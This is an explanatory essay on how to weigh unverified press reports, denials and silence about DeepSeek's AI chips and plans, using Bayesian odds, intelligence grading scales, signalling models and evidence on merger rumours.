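# Judging unverified reports about a secretive AI developer's chips and plans

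## What outsiders try to learn about a secretive AI developer

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that builds large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and publishes them for anyone to download. Outsiders can only estimate how many accelerators it has (chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units and Huawei's Ascend processors). DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the company trained its V3 model on a cluster of 2,048 chips. A few weeks later, *DeepSeek Debates* (2025), by the industry analysts Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, estimated that the company had access to around 50,000. DeepSeek seldom answers journalists' questions. It did not answer questions about its chips in June 2025, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, or in February 2026, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek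 trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026).

That makes DeepSeek an opaque developer, meaning one that does not disclose its hardware, sources of supply or plans in a form outsiders can check. Outsiders have to piece these together from press reports with unnamed sources, official allegations, leaks, denials, technical papers, satellite images and trade records. Some of the apparent disagreement comes from people answering different questions. The figure of 2,048 chips covers only the training of one model, while the larger figure covers every chip DeepSeek might use for any purpose, so both could be right.

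### Questions that reports tend to merge

It is hard to say which chips belong to DeepSeek. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, invested in 10,000 Nvidia A100s in 2021, and Patel and colleagues believe that the two firms share their chips and use them for both trading and AI. "DeepSeek's chips" might therefore mean chips it owns, chips its parent lets it use, or whatever part of the shared pool is free in a given month. The analysts wrote that DeepSeek has "access to" its chips, which is a weaker claim than saying it owns them.

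A developer can also use chips that neither it nor its parent has owned. In The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026), the investor Stephen Wu describes a customer in Shenzhen logging in to Nvidia GPUs in the Johor region of Malaysia. A count of chips inside China would not include them. A US official alleged in June 2025 that DeepSeek was seeking such remote access in Southeast Asia, NDTV reported.

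Outsiders also try to learn how a developer got its chips, but they can seldom tell from the hardware, because a smuggled Nvidia chip is the same as one sold openly. In November 2026, researchers at UnemploymentLabs linked DeepSeek's newest models to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. According to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), they wrote that their finding does not establish where the chips were, how the developers got access to them or whether anyone violated export controls.

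Outsiders also try to learn what a developer's chips were used for. DeepSeek released its model V4 in April 2026, and ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) concludes that the company probably trained it on Nvidia GPUs. The same article notes that Huawei confirmed a day after the release that its Ascend systems could run the model. The reports "V4 runs on Huawei" and "V4 needed Nvidia" can therefore both be true, because the first concerns serving users and the second concerns training.

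Plans are harder to verify than chips already in use, because there is nothing yet to inspect. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* cites two people who said that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he expected Huawei to begin delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. Even if Liang said this and meant it, the chips could still arrive late or be used for something else.

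### Training stages, chip types and a common unit

Developing and running a model involves three kinds of computing. Pre-training is the long first run, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it (14.8 trillion tokens, or word fragments, for DeepSeek's V3). Post-training is shorter and teaches the model to answer usefully or to reason through a problem. Inference is running the finished model for users, and it continues for as long as anyone uses the model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists V3's training time in hours of use of a single Nvidia H800 chip: 2,664,000 for pre-training (about 96% of the total), 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training. DeepSeek calculated a total cost of $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, and stated that this excludes earlier research and trial runs.

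A reported training cost may cover only one stage of a model's development. In September 2025 DeepSeek said that training R1, its model for step-by-step reasoning, had cost $294,000, and news outlets ran headlines such as CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. But R1 is a further-trained version of an existing model, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out that DeepSeek had already spent roughly $6 million on that base model. Neither figure includes inference, which competes with training for the same chips. When DeepSeek limited the length of documents its chatbot would read in November 2026, people familiar with the matter attributed the limit to a shift of computing power towards training, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal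 story.

The A100 is the oldest chip in these accounts, and DeepSeek first acknowledged owning some in September 2025. Nvidia's H100 came next and is the usual basis for comparison. It belongs to the Hopper generation, as do the H800 and H20, two versions that Nvidia made for China. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to hide this delay by making V3's chips calculate and communicate at the same time. The H20 calculates far more slowly than the H100 but has more memory and faster memory, which Patel and colleagues say has helped DeepSeek with inference. Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which according to ChinaTalk effectively doubles the computing power available from older chips.

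Among Chinese chips, Huawei's Ascend 910C joins two processors in a single package. The newer Ascend 950 also handles 4-bit numbers, and Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of one version, the 950PR, in 2026.

A raw count of such chips means little because their speeds differ, so analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing speed. They multiply the count of each type by its speed relative to the H100 and add up the results. Nvidia's specifications put the H20 at about 15% of the H100's speed, so a developer with 1,000 H100s, 1,000 H800s and 1,000 H20s has 3,000 chips but only 1,000 + 1,000 + 150 = 2,150 H100-equivalents. US regulators use a similar measure, total processing performance (TPP). The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that a threshold of 12 million TPP in one of their rules corresponds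 to about 750 H100s, so one H100 has a TPP of about 16,000.

The conversion is rough. It counts an H800 as a full H100, even though the H800 has slower links to other chips, which matter when thousands of chips work on one model. It also undervalues the H20 for inference, where memory matters more than it does in training.

### The dates that decide whether a holding was lawful

US export controls prohibit the sale of advanced chips to China and some other destinations, or require a licence for it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. BIS dates its original restrictions to 7 October 2022, and they made it illegal for Nvidia to export the A100 and the H100 to China. High-Flyer bought A100s in 2021, before these restrictions existed, but sending an H100 to a Chinese company without a licence in 2023 would have violated them.

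The H800 could lawfully be exported to China for about a year. The Standard's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang visited DeepSeek for tech advice* reports that Nvidia built the chip to fit within the 2022 limits and that Washington extended the restrictions to it in October 2023. BIS released that rule on 17 October, and it took effect on 17 November, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). H800s in a DeepSeek cluster are therefore no sign of wrongdoing unless someone can show that they arrived after the ban.

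A less familiar requirement, dating from the same November, obliges exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a company that is headquartered in China or has a Chinese ultimate parent, even if the recipient is in a third country. In January 2025 the Biden administration folded this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into a worldwide licensing scheme called the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the scheme's new requirements, which left it unclear whether the older one still applied. BIS confirmed that it did only on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which also let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they had. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) relays a claim that Chinese subsidiaries abroad may have bought hundreds of thousands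 of advanced chips in the intervening year. Whether those purchases were unlawful depends on how much weight one gives to guidance issued afterwards.

The US has also loosened some controls. On 15 January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export certain chips to China and began judging applications case by case (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The change mainly helps sales of the H200, a Hopper chip more powerful than the H100, and the US government takes 25% of those sales. Few H200s have reached China, partly because of American conditions and partly, it seems, because Beijing is reluctant to buy them. The US still bars exports of Blackwell chips to China.

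Rented chips were the last to come under export control. BIS had long advised that its rules did not cover companies that only provide computing capacity, because they ship nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS (2026) announced a change on 15 November 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that it took effect four days later. Suppliers now need a licence for covered chips if they know that the data centre receiving them will give a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million TPP. Data centres that already provided such access have 90 days to obtain a licence, The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports. A Chinese developer that rented several thousand Blackwells in Malaysia early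 in 2026 may well have broken no rule, but a data centre that started offering it the same service in December would need a licence.

### Why the developer keeps quiet and others keep asking

A developer has a legal motive for silence, because naming its chips and saying when they arrived would give investigators the facts they need. Naming a supplier can also put that supplier's financing at risk. Hindustan Times reported that within days of the November 2026 rule, bankers were rethinking loans for Nvidia chips that Singapore's Aolani Cloud planned to use for the Chinese company ByteDance.

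A developer may also keep quiet about how much computing power went into a model because rivals could use the figure to work out how much of the model's quality came from better methods. A company known for thrift may also want to protect that reputation. Patel and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek left the computing power out of its original R1 paper because the figure would have revealed more GPUs than its public image suggested.

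DeepSeek also has to consider its own government. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) that DeepSeek made V4 run well on Huawei chips, reportedly at Beijing's direction. ChinaTalk describes DeepSeek as the laboratory that, more than any other, had to prove the worth of Chinese chips. Such a company would find it embarrassing to admit that it depends on Nvidia, even if it bought every chip legally. A law-abiding developer could have most of these motives, so silence alone is poor evidence of smuggling.

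Outsiders want the answers because American policy depends on them, though people draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that selling chips to China removes Huawei's incentive to catch up. Saif Khan, another former White House official, told Reuters that DeepSeek's reliance on smuggled Blackwells shows how short of chips China is, and that approving H200 sales would be a lifeline for the country. Much of the worry is military. McGuire argued in the same story that companies that flout export controls cannot be trusted to keep American chips away from the Chinese armed forces.

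Investors also have money at stake. In January 2025, Nvidia lost a record $600 billion in market value in one day because investors believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on a fraction of the usual resources, according to TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI costs far exceed $5.5 million claim*.

### DeepSeek and High-Flyer

DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou. Its owner, Zhejiang High-Flyer Asset Management, adopted AI early for its trading and spun DeepSeek off in 2023. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek alone at first, when outside investors saw no business in it. Patel and colleagues counted about 150 employees in January 2025 and found that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so fewer outside firms know what is in them. In June 2026, DeepSeek raised $7 billion in its first funding round from backers including Tencent, the battery maker CATL and a state AI fund, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek suspends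 fundraising after founder’s alleged US-China AI comments go viral* (2026). The company has begun preparing to sell shares to the public, which normally brings more disclosure.

### The main reports, by date

- December 2024: DeepSeek publishes the V3 report, with its cluster of 2,048 H800s.
- January 2025: Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, says that DeepSeek has 50,000 H100s, a remark that heise online's *DeepSeek* sets beside an analysts' breakdown by chip type.
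- June 2025: A US official tells Reuters that DeepSeek has "large volumes" of H100s and sought to use shell companies to evade export controls, as Taipei Times (2025) reports. Nvidia replies that DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800s.
- September 2025: DeepSeek acknowledges that it owns A100s and states that it trained R1 on 512 H800s.
- December 2025: The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* cites six people who say that DeepSeek is using several thousand smuggled Blackwells. Nvidia calls the alleged scheme "farfetched".
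- February 2026: A US official tells Reuters that DeepSeek trained its coming model on Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia.
- April 2026: DeepSeek releases V4 without naming the chips that trained it.
- July 2026: Remarks attributed to Liang about dependence on Nvidia spread online, and DeepSeek suspends its second funding round.
- October 2026: The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* describes DeepSeek's part in the design of future Ascend processors.
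- November 2026: UnemploymentLabs publishes its finding about Blackwell and V4. The Wall Street Journal reports that DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Ascend chips.

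## How far a report should change a belief

Suppose a newspaper reports, citing unnamed officials, that an AI developer trained its latest model on banned chips. A second newspaper then runs much the same story, and the developer denies it. A reader can use Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, to work out how much weight the two reports and the denial each deserve.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

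The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds. New evidence changes the odds by a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The evidence supports the claim if the ratio is above 1 and counts against it if the ratio is below 1. CIA analysts used this form of the rule in an in-house test programme.

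The starting odds should come from a base rate if there is one, which is the share of similar cases in which the claim turned out to be true. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that one in five developers in a comparable position has trained on banned chips, which gives a starting probability of 20%, and that a newspaper would have a 30% chance of printing such a story if it were true and a 10% chance if it were false, a ratio of 3.

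The second newspaper's reporters mostly call the same officials. Once the first story is out, there is a 60% chance they would print their own version if the claim were true and a 50% chance if it were false, a ratio of 1.2. The developer would be about equally likely to issue a denial either way, with a 76% chance if the claim were true and an 80% chance if it were false, a ratio of 0.95.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
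|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| First report | 3 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Second report, mostly a repeat | 1.2 | 0.90 | 47% |
| Denial | 0.95 | 0.86 | 46% |

A reader who took the second report as independent would multiply the odds by 3 again, to 2.25, and give the claim a 69% probability before the denial. The extra 22 percentage points come from counting the same officials twice.

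The base rate matters as much as the reports do. The first report would raise the probability from 5% to only 14%, but from 50% it would raise it to 75%. For secretive developers the base rate is itself uncertain, because few companies are comparable and outsiders do not know the truth about most of them.

The starting figure of 20% above is a share of developers. If someone started instead from the share of similar press reports that later proved true, multiplying that share by 3 would count the first report twice, because it already reflects a newspaper having printed the story.

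### Reports that share an origin

The likelihood ratio for a second report depends on whether it is independent of the first. If the second newspaper merely rewrote the first one's story, it would have done so whether or not the claim was true, so its ratio is 1. If its reporters found their own sources, who had no contact with the first set of officials, the ratio should be close to the full 3.

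In *From Unreliable Sources*, Tucker (2023) applies this to intelligence services that depend on human informants. He measures reliability by how much of the original information reaches the listener, so reliabilities multiply along a chain. If one source preserves 50% of the information and the next preserves 90% of what it receives, 45% of the original remains. When an official tells a reporter what a colleague read in a classified summary, information can be lost at each step even if everyone is honest.

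Independent sources that agree can be much stronger evidence than any one of them alone. Tucker imagines two people who each say they have forgotten a seven-digit number and are asked to guess it. If both give the same number, it almost certainly comes from somewhere real, because the chance of two random guesses matching is one in ten million. An investigator would still have to rule out ordinary explanations, such as both people giving the phone number of a familiar taxi firm.

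Agreement on a yes-or-no question is much weaker evidence than agreement on specific details. Tucker calculates that it takes at least seven independent sources to bring the probability of accidental agreement below 1%. Two reports therefore add little support to each other if they agree only that a developer has banned chips. Their agreement would be hard to explain as coincidence if they independently named the same building and the same number of chips.

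Each detail that a single source adds makes the whole story less probable in advance. Tucker writes that German and American intelligence believed the Iraqi defector code-named Curveball partly because his account of mobile weapons factories was so elaborate, though no independent witness supported it.

Sources can also agree without having been in contact, because they want the same thing. Before Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982, Maronite Christian informants assured the Mossad that people would welcome Israeli troops as liberators. Tucker points out that the losing side in a civil war has good reason to tell any foreign power this, so the informants' agreement showed little beyond what they wanted. A similar problem arises when the sources are several officials who all favour tighter export controls.

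Intelligence services can make the same mistake with their own reports. NATO's *AJP-2.1*, a manual for military intelligence staff, warns against circular reporting, in which a unit supports its own report with another unit's intelligence before analysts have combined all the sources. The analysts may then receive the same observation twice and count it as two.

Newspaper readers usually cannot find out where unnamed sources got their information. So unless a second story adds details that the first one lacked, it is safer to assume that its likelihood ratio is not far above 1.

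### Evidence that leaves the odds where they were

A report with a likelihood ratio of 1 carries no information, because multiplying the odds by 1 leaves them unchanged. This can happen when a source would say the same thing whether or not the claim was true. If a spokesman rejects 90% of true allegations and 90% of false ones, his denial has a ratio of 0.9 / 0.9 = 1. If he rejected only 5% of each, the ratio would still be 1. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, describes the general case as a pooling equilibrium, in which senders with different private information all send the same signal and the receiver learns nothing from it.

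The ratio is also 1 when a claim implies that nobody will ever find evidence for it. Take the claim that a developer hides its banned chips so well that no trace can surface. There will be no trace whether that claim is true or the developer has no banned chips, so the lack of evidence should not change the claim's probability. That probability should start out lower than the probability that the developer has banned chips at all, because the claim also requires perfect concealment.

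By the same arithmetic, if finding a smuggled server would raise the odds that a smuggling claim is true, then searching for one and not finding it must lower them, at least slightly.

### What a failed search is worth

How much an empty search lowers the odds that the chips exist depends on how good the search was. Let *d* be the probability that the search would have found the chips if they were there, and assume for now that it never raises a false alarm. The probability of finding nothing is then 1 − *d* if the chips exist and 1 if they do not. The likelihood ratio of an empty search is therefore 1 − *d*, so the odds fall by the fraction *d*.

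After the first report, the reader put the probability at 43%, or odds of 0.75. Suppose a search then finds nothing. If it had a 90% chance of finding the chips if they were there, the odds would fall to 0.075, a probability of 7%. If it had only a 10% chance, the odds would fall to 0.675, a probability of 40%. If it could not have found the chips, the probability would stay at 43%, however much effort went into the search.

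If false alarms occur with probability *f*, the ratio becomes (1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*). If a method is equally likely to report chips whether or not they exist, *d* equals *f*, and neither a positive nor a negative result is evidence about the chips.

People who believe a claim often respond to an empty search by saying that the developer must have hidden the chips well. The rule allows this explanation, but the empty search still makes the claim less likely. Suppose the original 43% was split evenly between a careless developer, whom the search was certain to catch, and a careful one, whom it could never catch. The empty search eliminates the careless half, so the odds drop from 0.75 to 0.375 and the probability falls to 27%, all of it now for the case in which the developer was careful.

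Estimating *d* is the hard part. Tucker notes that large secret programmes need buildings and staff, so they ought to produce signals that satellite images might pick up. A few crates of servers in a rented hall need much less, so not seeing them in the images would be weak evidence that they don't exist.

### The Admiralty scale

Intelligence services have their own tools for these judgements, and the best known grades a source separately from what the source says. Analysts have used this system, the Admiralty Code, since the 1940s, according to Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), who tested how people interpret its grades. NATO adopted it too. Valentina Dragos posted the definitions from NATO's 2003 version, STANAG 2511, to an online forum. In short, they are:

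| Letter | The source | Number | The information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Has a proven record and deserves full trust | 1 | A separate source confirms it |
| B | Is usually reliable, with some doubt left | 2 | Probably true, but perhaps not from a separate source |
| C | Has been right now and then | 3 | Possibly true: unconfirmed, but in keeping with the target's past behaviour |
| D | Has been wrong more often than right | 4 | Doubtful: tends to clash with what analysts know |
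| E | Has shown that it deserves no trust | 5 | Improbable: contradicts earlier reports or clashes sharply with past behaviour |
| F | Is new to the service | 6 | Analysts have nothing to compare it with |

The letter is based on the source's record, and the number on how well the information fits with what analysts already have. B2 means the source is usually reliable and the information is probably true, while B6 means the source is usually reliable but nobody can yet assess the information. Analysts rate the two separately because a source's record doesn't settle whether a particular report is true.

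Press reports get poor grades if these definitions are applied strictly. A newspaper reader would have to give almost every unnamed official an F, though the reporter may know enough to give the same person a B. A report can earn a 1 only if analysts are certain that its information comes from a different source than the earlier reports. Otherwise the best possible grade is a 2, and then only if the earlier reports were good enough and numerous enough. Two press stories that both cite unnamed people can hardly ever earn a 1, because readers cannot establish that the people are different.

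Tucker translates the scale into the terms of Bayes' rule, treating reliability as the probability of the report if the claim is true and credibility as the probability of the claim beforehand. He objects that the scale never combines the two grades. The scale omits the probability of the report if the claim were false, which is needed to calculate the likelihood ratio. He also objects to basing the letter grade on a source's past record, since an adversary can feed analysts a long run of true but trivial reports and then slip in one damaging lie.

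### Likelihood and confidence

Grades describe single reports. For conclusions, American intelligence agencies follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also known as ICD 203. It ties each expression of likelihood to a range: almost no chance (1–5%), very unlikely (5–20%), unlikely (20–45%), roughly even chance (45–55%), likely (55–80%), very likely (80–95%) and almost certain (95–99%). Analysts must also separate what their sources reported from their own assumptions, consider alternative explanations, and describe how good the sources are.

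In the worked example, the reader who arrived at 46% would write "roughly even chance". The reader who counted the second report as independent would be at 68% after the denial and would write "likely". Policymakers could easily treat those two terms differently, even though both readers had the same facts.

The directive distinguishes the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgement, and it forbids stating both in the same sentence. Two people may both judge a claim 46% likely, one after months with shipping records and the other after reading two newspaper stories. The second should have less confidence, and one good document might change that person's estimate a lot.

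As a rough guide, NATO's manual ties high confidence to good information from several kinds of intelligence collection, and low confidence to fragmentary information or doubtful sources. The manual also defines its own likelihood words, with different limits from ODNI's, so an event with a probability of 85% is "likely" on NATO's scale and "very likely" on ODNI's.

Likelihood and confidence are hard to separate cleanly. According to a paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), the 2007 version of ICD 203 required confidence levels without defining them, so each agency chose its own criteria, and later revisions did not end the confusion. The two scales also constrain each other. In the paper's example, an analyst writes that Sylvania "almost certainly" will invade Freedonia but expresses low confidence in that judgment, which makes no sense because weak evidence cannot support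 near-certainty. An estimate of 46% does not conflict with low confidence in this way. Most claims about opaque developers fall in this middle range, where a separate statement of confidence is most useful.

### Competing hypotheses

Bayes' rule as used so far compares a claim with its denial. Often there are several explanations, and a report that seems to support one may fit the others equally well. Heuer (1999) offers a method for comparing them in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book that grew out of articles he wrote for CIA analysts. He calls the method a proven process in his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, though experimenters have since disputed that.

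The method has eight steps, which lecture slides from Stony Brook University list in brief. The analyst identifies the hypotheses, lists the evidence and arranges both in a matrix. The analyst then refines the matrix, draws conclusions, analyses how far they depend on particular items, reports them, and names future events that would show the assessment to be wrong. A small matrix for the chips that trained DeepSeek's V4 could look like this:

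| Evidence | Smuggled Blackwells | Blackwells rented abroad | Only older or Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek does not comment | fits | fits | fits |
| Huawei confirms that V4 runs on Ascend | fits | fits | fits |
| UnemploymentLabs links V4 to Blackwell | fits | fits | conflicts |
| Six people tell The Information of smuggled Blackwells | fits | conflicts | conflicts |
| A US official places the Blackwells in Inner Mongolia | fits | conflicts | conflicts |

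An analyst reads the matrix row by row, looking for evidence that conflicts with a hypothesis. The first two rows fit every hypothesis, so their likelihood ratio is about 1 and the analyst can drop them. The third counts against the idea that DeepSeek used only older or Chinese chips, but it doesn't help distinguish smuggling from renting. Only the last two rows do that, and both come from unnamed people whose accounts may share an origin.

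The matrix makes that dependence easy to see, which is its main advantage over a list of arguments for the favourite explanation. But "conflicts" can mean anything from mild surprise to near-impossibility, and an analyst who only counts conflicts will give two rows with the same origin twice the weight of one.

### Why a party may prefer to leave others unsure

Denials and refusals to comment tend to have ratios near 1, which economists explain with the idea of cheap talk, meaning statements that have no direct effect on anyone's payoff. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows her own ability, and an employer who does not. If Sally would be miserable in a job that did not suit her, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays more, the employer learns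 nothing from her claim to be able. A company accused of evading export controls is in much the same position as Sally in the second case, because it wants outsiders to think it is innocent whether or not it is.

Many sources have interests that partly conflict with the reader's. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a better-informed party in this position will in effect report only a range in which the truth lies, and that communication can be more informative when the two sides' interests are more alike.

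In an invented example, outsiders know that a developer has between 0 and 100,000 accelerators and consider every number equally likely. Their best estimate is the middle of whatever range they believe. To protect its reputation for thrift, the developer wants them to think it has 10,000 fewer accelerators than it does. An exact figure from the developer would not be credible, because outsiders would add 10,000 to it and the developer, expecting this, would understate by more.

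The developer can still credibly choose between two vague statements: "under 70,000", which leads outsiders to estimate 35,000, and "over 70,000", which leads them to estimate 85,000. A developer with exactly 70,000 chips would like them to believe 60,000, which is 25,000 away from either estimate, so it has no preference between the statements. With fewer chips it prefers the first statement and with more it prefers the second, so it picks the true one. The more it wants to understate, the higher the dividing line. Once it wants outsiders to believe it has 25,000 fewer chips than it does, the line reaches 100,000, the top of the range, and they can learn nothing about the number from what it says.

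Some statements are risky to falsify. Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, describes a range of cases between statements that a party can falsify without consequence and disclosures that it can withhold but cannot fake. A false statement in a share prospectus can bring lawsuits, so a guilty company would hesitate to make one. If a guilty company would deny the claim there with 30% probability and an innocent one with 80%, the ratio is 0.375. In the worked example, such a denial would have lowered the reader's belief from 47% to 25%.

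A developer's silence suggests that its chips are unlawful only if a developer with lawful chips would be likely to produce the invoices. In some economic models, everyone with good news proves it, so the listener can infer bad news from silence. This inference fails when parties with good news and parties with bad news both gain from leaving others unsure.

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) shows how this can happen. In its model, a small power may have acquired advanced weapons, and a big power must decide whether to attack. The small power can admit inspectors, who cost little and never make mistakes, but it may still refuse. If the inspectors found no weapons, an opportunistic big power would attack at once. If they found some, it might conclude that the small power's leader was the rare kind who would share them with terrorists, and attack for that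 reason. The model always has an equilibrium, a state in which each side does the best it can given what the other does, where the small power never reveals anything. It also always has one with full disclosure, so ambiguity is possible but not inevitable.

Ambiguity can make both sides better off, because a country that others think might be armed has less need to arm itself. But the big power sometimes attacks an armed country that it would have left alone if it had known about the weapons.

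Iraq shows why a refusal is hard to interpret. Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s, and Baliga and Sjöström write that he appears to have chosen ambiguity both times. An observer who took his evasions as proof of weapons would have been right in the first period and wrong in the second.

*Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country with two potential enemies, one inclined to attack if the country is weak and the other if it is becoming strong. Under some conditions, the country does best to keep both unsure of its strength. DeepSeek does not face invasion, but Washington and Beijing are both watching it, so it may have a similar reason to stay ambiguous. A company in that position would keep quiet whether it was smuggling chips or obeying the law, so its silence would have a likelihood ratio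 close to 1.

### The objection that the numbers are false precision

Many people distrust all such calculations. Nobody has measured how often officials leak true stories about chips, so the ratio of 3 is a guess, and readers can mistake a result like 46% for a measurement. Intelligence agencies have faced this problem for decades. The US Defense Intelligence Agency began adding percentages to two of its main product lines in January 1976, according to a CIA history of the experiment, and later dropped the trial. The National Intelligence University's paper records a similar criticism of confidence levels, that they convey "a false sense of precision".

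Tucker answers that exact values are unnecessary when the gap between the explanations is wide enough. That works for his example of a seven-digit number, where two witnesses are so unlikely to agree by accident that nobody needs to know how reliable either one is. It works less well for a secretive developer, because there are usually only a few reports, their origins are uncertain, and they contain little detail to compare.

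A better defence is that writing down numbers exposes double counting even when the numbers are guesses. The worked example could use generous ranges instead of single figures: a base rate between 10% and 30%, a ratio between 2 and 5 for the first report, and one between 1 and 1.5 for the second. The result before the denial is then between 18% and 76%, a range that reflects how little the reader knows. If the reader treats the second report as independent, with the same ratio as the first, the range becomes 31% to 91%. This error raises the result whichever guesses the reader prefers. Anyone who arrives at 69% has to write down a ratio of 3 for the second report as well, and others can then ask whether the second newspaper had its own sources.

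## How rumours and estimates of secret programmes fared once the truth was known

The worked example's likelihood ratio of 3 for a newspaper report was a guess, because outsiders have seldom learned the truth about an AI developer's chips. In some other fields, outsiders have been able to check rumours and estimates against the truth. A rumoured takeover either leads to a bid or doesn't, experimenters can give analysts a problem with a known answer, and photographs, inspectors or an invading army have settled several disputes about secret weapons.

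### Merger rumours in the press

Ahern and Sosyura (2015), in *Rumor Has It*, collected 501 takeover rumours from between 2000 and 2011 and traced each one to the first article that reported it. They then searched a database of merger bids for a public offer for the company within a year, and found one in 167 cases, or 33%.

The press's record looks much worse when the rumours are judged on timing and bidder as well as on whether a bid eventually came. Only 15.8% of the rumours led to a bid within a month, 15% named the right bidder, and 8.4% met both conditions.

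On the other hand, the 33% understates how often journalists were reporting something real. If two companies were in serious talks that later collapsed, the rumour counts as false even though the reporter was right at the time.

Rumours of a bid were less likely to come true if the company had a famous brand. The odds of a bid were 1.65 times as high for companies without one. If a rumour about an obscure company had a 35% chance of coming true, a rumour about an otherwise similar household name would have a chance of about 25%. Ahern and Sosyura suggest that newspapers will print a weaker story if it is likely to attract more readers. DeepSeek has been famous since January 2025, so editors are probably tempted to do the same with stories about it.

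Articles about takeover rumours were also more accurate than average when they stated a price, listed possible bidders or described talks as already under way, and less accurate when they used many words like "maybe" and "appears". Details can be a sign of good access because a reporter with a good source has more of them to give, even though each added detail makes the whole story less probable. This sign is only useful if nobody passing the story along is inventing things.

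Accuracy depended more on the reporter than on the newspaper. Reporters were more accurate if they were older, had a journalism degree or specialised in the company's industry. Of the 24 first reports in the sample by Dennis Berman of The Wall Street Journal, 62.5% came true, compared with about 39% for his newspaper as a whole. A reporter's record on chips may therefore be a better guide to a story about chips than the name of the newspaper.

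About 92% of the rumours came from anonymous sources, and anonymity had no measurable effect on accuracy. The comparison is weak because only about 40 articles named a source, but it doesn't support dismissing a story because its sources are anonymous. The target company declined to comment in 46% of cases, so a refusal to comment was a common response to both true and false rumours.

A rumour was more likely to come true if more newspapers covered it on the first day. But when a team including Susan Shu studied more than 300 merger rumours that circulated on Twitter between 2009 and 2014, heavily tweeted ones were no more likely to come true, Boston College reports. One plausible reason is that some newspapers call their own contacts before they repeat a story, while people who retweet it do not.

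Investors lose money by believing false takeover rumours, and they could partly distinguish true rumours from false ones. On the day a rumour was first reported, shares in companies that later received a bid beat the market by 6.9%, compared with 3.0% for the other rumoured targets. Investors still believed the rumours too readily on average, since the typical target's shares fell back by 1.4% over the next ten days.

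### Experiments with the Admiralty scale

Unlike newspaper readers, intelligence officers can grade their sources, but the grades convey less than they appear to. In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, Samet (1975) tested 37 US Army captains who were finishing a course for intelligence officers. In two sessions a fortnight apart, the captains estimated how likely a report was to be true for each combination of source grade (A to E) and information grade (1 to 5).

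The captains ranked the combinations in a similar order but assigned them different probabilities. "Possibly true" meant 40% to one officer and 80% to another. "Not usually reliable" ranged from 15% to 70%. An analyst who passes on a report with such a grade therefore has little idea what probability the next reader will assign to it.

Under the Army manual, officers were supposed to treat the two grades as independent. Only 10 of the 37 did so, and the rest assumed that a reliable source's report would also have a good information grade. Officers in the field also tended to give matching grades. In an earlier exercise that Samet describes, 87% of the graded reports had pairs such as A1, B2 or C3, and 74% were B2. In practice, the two grades together were hardly more informative than a single grade, although the scale allowed 36 combinations.

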